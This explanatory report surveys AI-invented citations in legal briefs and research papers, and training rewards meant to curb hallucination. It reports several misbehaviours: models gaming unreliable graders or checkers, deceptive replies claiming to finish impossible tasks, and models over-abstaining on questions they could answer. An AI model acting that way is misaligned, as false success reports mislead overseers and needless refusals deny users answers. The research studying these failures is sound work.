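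Penalties for fabricated citations vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered the lawyer to take a three-hour course on using AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits, though their credibility is "in tatters". New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented cases waste the other side's money and can harm the judges falsely named as having written them.

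Looking up each case in a legal database would catch the invented ones, but not real cases that the model had misdescribed. Specialist tools can still misdescribe cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Invented references in research papers

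Scientific papers contained bad references long before chatbots, so a reference that can't be found isn't necessarily an AI hallucination. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, therefore measured how the share of unmatched references changed over time. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, searched for each title in large databases, and then searched Google Scholar for the titles they hadn't found. The share without a match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. They attribute the increase to language models.

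| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% |
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |

These small shares add up to an estimated 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, so a handful of wholly fake papers can't account for the total. The method can't identify which references a model invented, but papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

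The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause may be AI search and research assistants, which supply references automatically. This seems to conflict with the evidence that search reduces fabrication, but both could be true if the new tools led many more researchers to let a model find their references. The data don't show which tool an author used or whether it was online.

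Naddaf and Quill reached a similar order of magnitude with a different method. *Nature*'s news team worked with the company Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference appeared not to exist. If the same share of the full sample held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of that year, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. The true number may well be higher, because the screening software flagged a few hundred more papers that nobody checked, and the sample came from five large publishers with the means to screen references.

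Screening stops some of these papers. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, but that 78.8% of invented references still got through. Among bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. Grounded AI finds about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. The two findings are compatible because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that journals had accepted, which excludes papers rejected for their references.

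Some bad references are garbled versions of real works. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that an article in a dental journal had cited a paper of his that he didn't recognize. The title resembled one he had used for a 2021 preprint, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. One of the article's co-authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected it in March 2026.

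Other editors now look for such references before publication. The machine-learning conference ICLR used software to screen more than 700,000 citations in submissions for 2026. The software flagged 9,000 citations in about 1,000 manuscripts for people to check, and the organisers rejected the manuscripts in which they confirmed hallucinated references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references and doesn't let their authors resubmit.

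## Training models to abstain and to stay with the evidence

Link checkers and journal editors catch a model's errors after it makes them. Developers can also try to prevent errors by changing what they reward in training. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing, so the simplest change is to score abstention above a wrong answer.

### Rewards with three outcomes

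Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. More generally, suppose abstaining earns a points and a wrong answer costs λ. Guessing then pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p > (a + λ) / (1 + λ)

With TruthRL's values the break-even point is 50%.

Wei and colleagues also tried awarding 0.5 points for abstaining and deducting 0.5. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question.

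| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again cut right answers more (6.1 points) than wrong ones (3.6). The formula predicts roughly this, since a model with a break-even point of 75% should withhold some answers that are more likely right than wrong.

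Before training, the same model answered 48.8% of CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. Training that scored abstentions and wrong answers alike produced 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, with almost no abstentions. Compared with that training, the three-outcome reward halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points.

The drop in right answers was larger on question sets that the model hadn't trained on. Compared with the two-outcome reward, TruthRL lowered the share of right answers by 5.8 points on Natural Questions, 10.6 on HotpotQA and 11.1 on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. But it also lowered the share of wrong answers on all three, by 16 to 58 points.

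Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, kept the reward for abstaining at zero and varied the penalty for wrong answers. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition mathematics. Without a penalty, the model got 88.6% of the test problems right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers nearly in half, to 6.25%, and lowered correct answers by only one percentage point, to 87.6%. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only 63% right. Models trained on one set of medical questions showed a similar trade-off on a different set.

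The researchers also trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the models trained for one penalty each. This weakens the case for stating a confidence target in each question, at least for small models.

### When a model stops answering

Three-outcome rewards can make a model abstain too often. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment on logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on every puzzle when the penalty was 20. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on the easier puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell to 10%.

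In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the way training compares attempts at the same question. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If seven attempts are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention's reward is above the group's average of −0.875, so training makes abstaining more likely. The model uses the same weights for every question, so it also becomes more likely to abstain on questions it could have answered. Once every attempt is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

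Their remedy is to make the reward depend on whether any attempt in the group is right. If at least one is, correct answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Training starts with a mixture of this reward and ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, so that the model learns to answer what it can before it learns when to abstain.

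Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions and compared the methods on that dataset and three others: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Each cell gives the percentage right, then the percentage wrong.

| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 18.0 |
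| Right or wrong | 56.3 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 10.9 |

Training with KARL led to more right answers than training with TruthRL's reward on every set, but also more wrong ones. The extra wrong answers probably arise because KARL treats a question as known after a single success. If a model has a 10% chance of being right and makes eight attempts, at least one will succeed 57% of the time, and the reward then punishes abstention on a question that the model gets wrong 90% of the time. Still, TruthRL's reward is preferable on Natural Questions only if a wrong answer is at least 1.5 times as bad as a right one is good, and on ARC-Challenge only if it is at least about nine times as bad.

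TruthRL's reward worked much worse on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trained model abstained on 83% of Natural Questions, and its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Wei and colleagues reported a much smaller drop for the same model on the same set, from 27.7% to 23.5%, after training on CRAG. The training questions and settings evidently matter a great deal, and Gao and colleagues, who reported the larger drop, were testing a rival to their own method.

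*TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining more gradually, from 1 when every attempt at a question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. If the reward changes linearly between the two, the break-even point is still 50%, but the difference in reward between answering and abstaining is twice as large as in TruthRL.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically why a model may not recover. Suppose it answers a share s of the time. The push that training exerts on s is proportional to

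s × (1 − s)

which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers often add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the usual version of this term weakens by the same factor. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no push to start again. For this to happen, answering everything must lose points on average. That was true of the logic puzzles at a penalty of 20, where the model trained without a penalty would have scored −2.36 per puzzle.

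Dividing scores by their standard deviation, as DeepSeek's procedure does, can also cancel the effect of raising the penalty. Suppose fifteen of sixteen attempts are abstentions and one is a wrong answer. The wrong answer's final score is about −3.9 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a right answer in its place would score about +3.9. For a model that rarely answers, the break-even point is therefore a 50% chance of being right, whatever penalty the developer chose.

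A model's chance of being right also changes as it trains. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics, giving it b points for "I don't know" and r for a correct answer. At the start, 70% of the model's answers were correct, so answering earned more points on average than abstaining if 0.7 × r was greater than b. No run that met this condition ended with the model abstaining on nearly every problem. In some of their other tasks, models that started slightly below the threshold also kept answering, because their accuracy rose before training could eliminate their attempts to answer.

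One suggestion is to reward attempts generously at first and cut the reward later. In a logic task, a model could earn a reward either for an unproved claim or for the honest verdict with a valid justification. Three runs trained on this schedule still gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant problems. When the lower reward applied from the start, the rate fell to between 4% and 15% before finishing at 47% or lower.

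### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model can't collapse into silence if it has to answer every question and state how likely its answer is to be right. Whoever uses the model can then discard answers below a chosen confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way with a method called RLCR. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

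R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge predictions. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets −0.81, but one given with 10% confidence gets only −0.01. A right answer given with 90% confidence gets 0.99.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model gains by reporting its confidence accurately. The first term rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The Brier score alone would not ensure this because, like calibration error, it can be perfect even when every answer is wrong.

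Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the evidence was often incomplete. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right, other sets | Calibration error |
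|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With right-or-wrong training, the model seems to have claimed about 100% confidence almost every time. It answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and its calibration error was 37 points, exactly the share it got wrong. The same is true on the other sets. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error to 21 points, which is still large. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR lowered the calibration error on other subjects from 49 points to 25, while accuracy there was 1.6 points lower than with right-or-wrong training.

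RLCR doesn't make the model give fewer wrong answers. The trained model was still wrong on 38% of HotpotQA questions, and the benefit depends on someone using its stated confidence to filter out wrong answers. That filter would be imperfect, since a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Researchers disagree about whether training a model to report its confidence works better than training it to abstain. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained with their three-outcome reward scored higher than one trained like RLCR whenever errors carried a penalty. Che and colleagues recommend confidence reports instead, which they found raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. Each group favours the method it developed, and the result of the comparison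 probably depends on whether the three-outcome training avoids collapse.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained with RLCR still state only a few confidence values, and use the same ones for right and wrong answers. A likely reason, given in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that training can reinforce only the values a model already produces, so a model that never writes "30%" cannot be rewarded for doing so.

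### Rewards for each step

All the rewards so far depend on the final answer, so they can reinforce a false statement in the chain of thought that happens to precede a correct one. Li and Ng, who found more hallucination in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts, designed a method called FSPO to prevent this. A checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with supplied evidence, such as a Wikipedia passage. The reward is

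R = answer + (supported sentences − contradicted sentences) / all sentences

where the answer counts 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a chain of five sentences has three supported, one contradicted and one neutral ("Wait, let me check"), the second term is 0.4. A right answer then earns 1.4 and a wrong one 0.4. FSPO also adjusts individual sentences. In a successful attempt it makes a contradicted sentence less likely, and in a failed attempt it makes a supported sentence more likely.

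Li and Ng trained three small models on 2,000 questions with evidence and 8,000 ordinary mathematics problems. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 38.2% to 58.4% truthful answers on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% correct on HaluEval, neither of which was in the training data. Its accuracy on school mathematics also rose, from 65.2% to 89.5%.

These gains are measured against an untrained model, and ordinary reinforcement learning would account for some of them. In Li and Ng's graphs, FSPO also beats ordinary training on the same data, but by a smaller margin. Some of the HaluEval gain may also come from learning to reply in the expected form. One distilled model scored only 11.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between HaluEval's two options, so a lack of knowledge alone would not explain its score.

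Nie and colleagues reran FSPO on small reasoning models and compared it with their own method, FaithRL. When FaithRL's checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model writes a new continuation from just before it, so training can compare two attempts that are identical up to that sentence. If the final answer is right, each supported sentence gets a reward of 1 and each unsupported sentence gets −1. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1.

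A model could exploit this reward by repeating a safe sentence. Nie and colleagues therefore deduct 0.2 points the first time a sentence closely resembles an earlier one, 0.4 the second time, and so on, so the fifth restatement earns nothing.

They trained on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, then tested on HotpotQA and four other datasets. The table gives the average share of answers that were faithful to the supplied text and an accuracy score based on the words each answer shares with the reference answer.

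| Training | Distilled DeepSeek 1.5B: faithful | Accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B: faithful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| Final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 | 90.2% | 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 | 91.5% | 73.7 |

Rewarding only the final answer made Qwen3-1.7B's answers 8 points less faithful, with almost no gain in accuracy. FaithRL avoided that loss but raised faithfulness only 1.4 points above the untrained model's. It helped the DeepSeek model much more, and most of that benefit came from rewriting the continuations. Without that step, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness was 67.2%, barely higher than before training.

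FaithRL also reduced the share of unfaithful sentences in the DeepSeek model's chains of thought, from 21.0% to 7.5% on the news-article questions the model answered correctly.

Both FSPO and FaithRL use Vectara's HHEM as the checker, and an open version of HHEM did only moderately well when Tamber and colleagues compared it with human labels. A model trained against an unreliable checker may learn to write sentences that the checker accepts even though the text doesn't support them. Nie and colleagues reduced this risk by using a different model to judge the results, though they acknowledge that such judges also make mistakes.

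### Long answers

A reward used to train models on long-form answers has to discourage false claims without making the answers too short to be useful. If the reward were the share of claims that are true, a biography with nineteen true claims and one false one would score 0.95. A single safe sentence would score 1, so the model would learn to write that instead of the biography.

Applying three outcomes to each claim avoids this. If T is the number of true claims, F the number of false ones and λ the penalty, the reward becomes

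R = T − λ × F

A claim the model leaves out scores zero. With a penalty of 9, the biography scores 10 and the single sentence scores 1, and adding another claim raises the expected score only if that claim is more than 90% likely to be true. However, the model could raise its score by adding trivial facts that nobody asked for. A developer would also need to check for relevance and repetition, similar to FaithRL's deduction for restating a sentence.

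Applied to OpenAI's counts of claims in responses to ordinary ChatGPT prompts, this formula would score gpt-5-thinking higher than o3 at any penalty above about 0.6. OpenAI hasn't published the reward it used for long answers.

### Training with retrieved documents and search

After TruthRL training, giving a model retrieved documents mostly turned abstentions into right answers, but didn't reliably reduce wrong ones. Averaged over the four question sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong without documents, and 37.6% right and 14.6% wrong with them. Llama's right answers rose from 31.0% to 44.4%, and its wrong ones fell slightly, from 20.5% to 18.8%.

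In these experiments the model receives the documents instead of searching for them, so it can't learn from the reward to write better queries or open more pages. The missing paragraphs in Damani and colleagues' training data resemble a failed search more closely, because the model learns to lower its confidence when evidence is absent. But the model still earns reward for a correct answer that none of the paragraphs supports.

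A reward for correct answers gives a search-enabled model little reason to open a page. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, answers based on snippets were out of date 5.1 percentage points more often than those for which the model opened and cited a page. If reading the page accounted for the whole difference, it would raise the average reward by

0.051 × (1 + λ)

The gain is about 0.05 points with right-or-wrong scoring and 0.51 with a penalty of 9. If training also subtracts points for each extra step, the smaller gain could easily be too little to teach the model to read pages. A direct reward for opening pages would be easy to exploit, since a model could open a page and ignore it.

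Rewarding supported answers is more promising. For example, a correct answer could earn 1 point only if a cited passage supports it, while abstaining earns 0 and any other answer earns −1. A model with 80% confidence in an answer from memory but only a 30% chance of having found support for it would average −0.4 by answering, so it should abstain or search again. The model would therefore withhold many true answers, which may be acceptable for legal research but not for casual trivia. The score also wouldn't show whether the model used the passage or added the citation afterwards. Rewarding correct answers alone doesn't seem to improve citations, judging by the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested.

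### What OpenAI says it changed

The experiments on TruthRL, KARL, RLCR, FSPO and FaithRL all used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI has described its training of the much more capable GPT-5 models only in outline. In the August 2025 system card, OpenAI says it trained the models to browse effectively for current information and to hallucinate less when relying on memory. It doesn't give the rewards, the amount of data or how the training affected refusals.

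OpenAI gives more detail on how it trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure. It says reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident or to trick an unreliable grader, because successful attempts earn a high reward. It therefore gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle it couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the browser or made it return errors, or removed something essential from the request, such as an image the user was asking about.

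| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Abstained when it should, AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, and gpt-5-thinking improved by 30 to 78 points on them. On AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built, it improved by only 9 points and still failed to abstain on nearly half of the questions that called for it. The training seems to have carried over only partly to other kinds of unanswerable questions. The AbstentionBench figure doesn't show how often the model declined questions it could have answered.

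OpenAI compared o3 with gpt-5-thinking, so other differences between the two models may explain some of the improvement. A controlled test would train the same model with and without the impossible tasks. Shi and colleagues did this on a small scale with unanswerable mathematics problems and found a large effect, which makes OpenAI's account plausible. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis later measured lower hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra, but these are harder to interpret because they don't show which change in training produced them.
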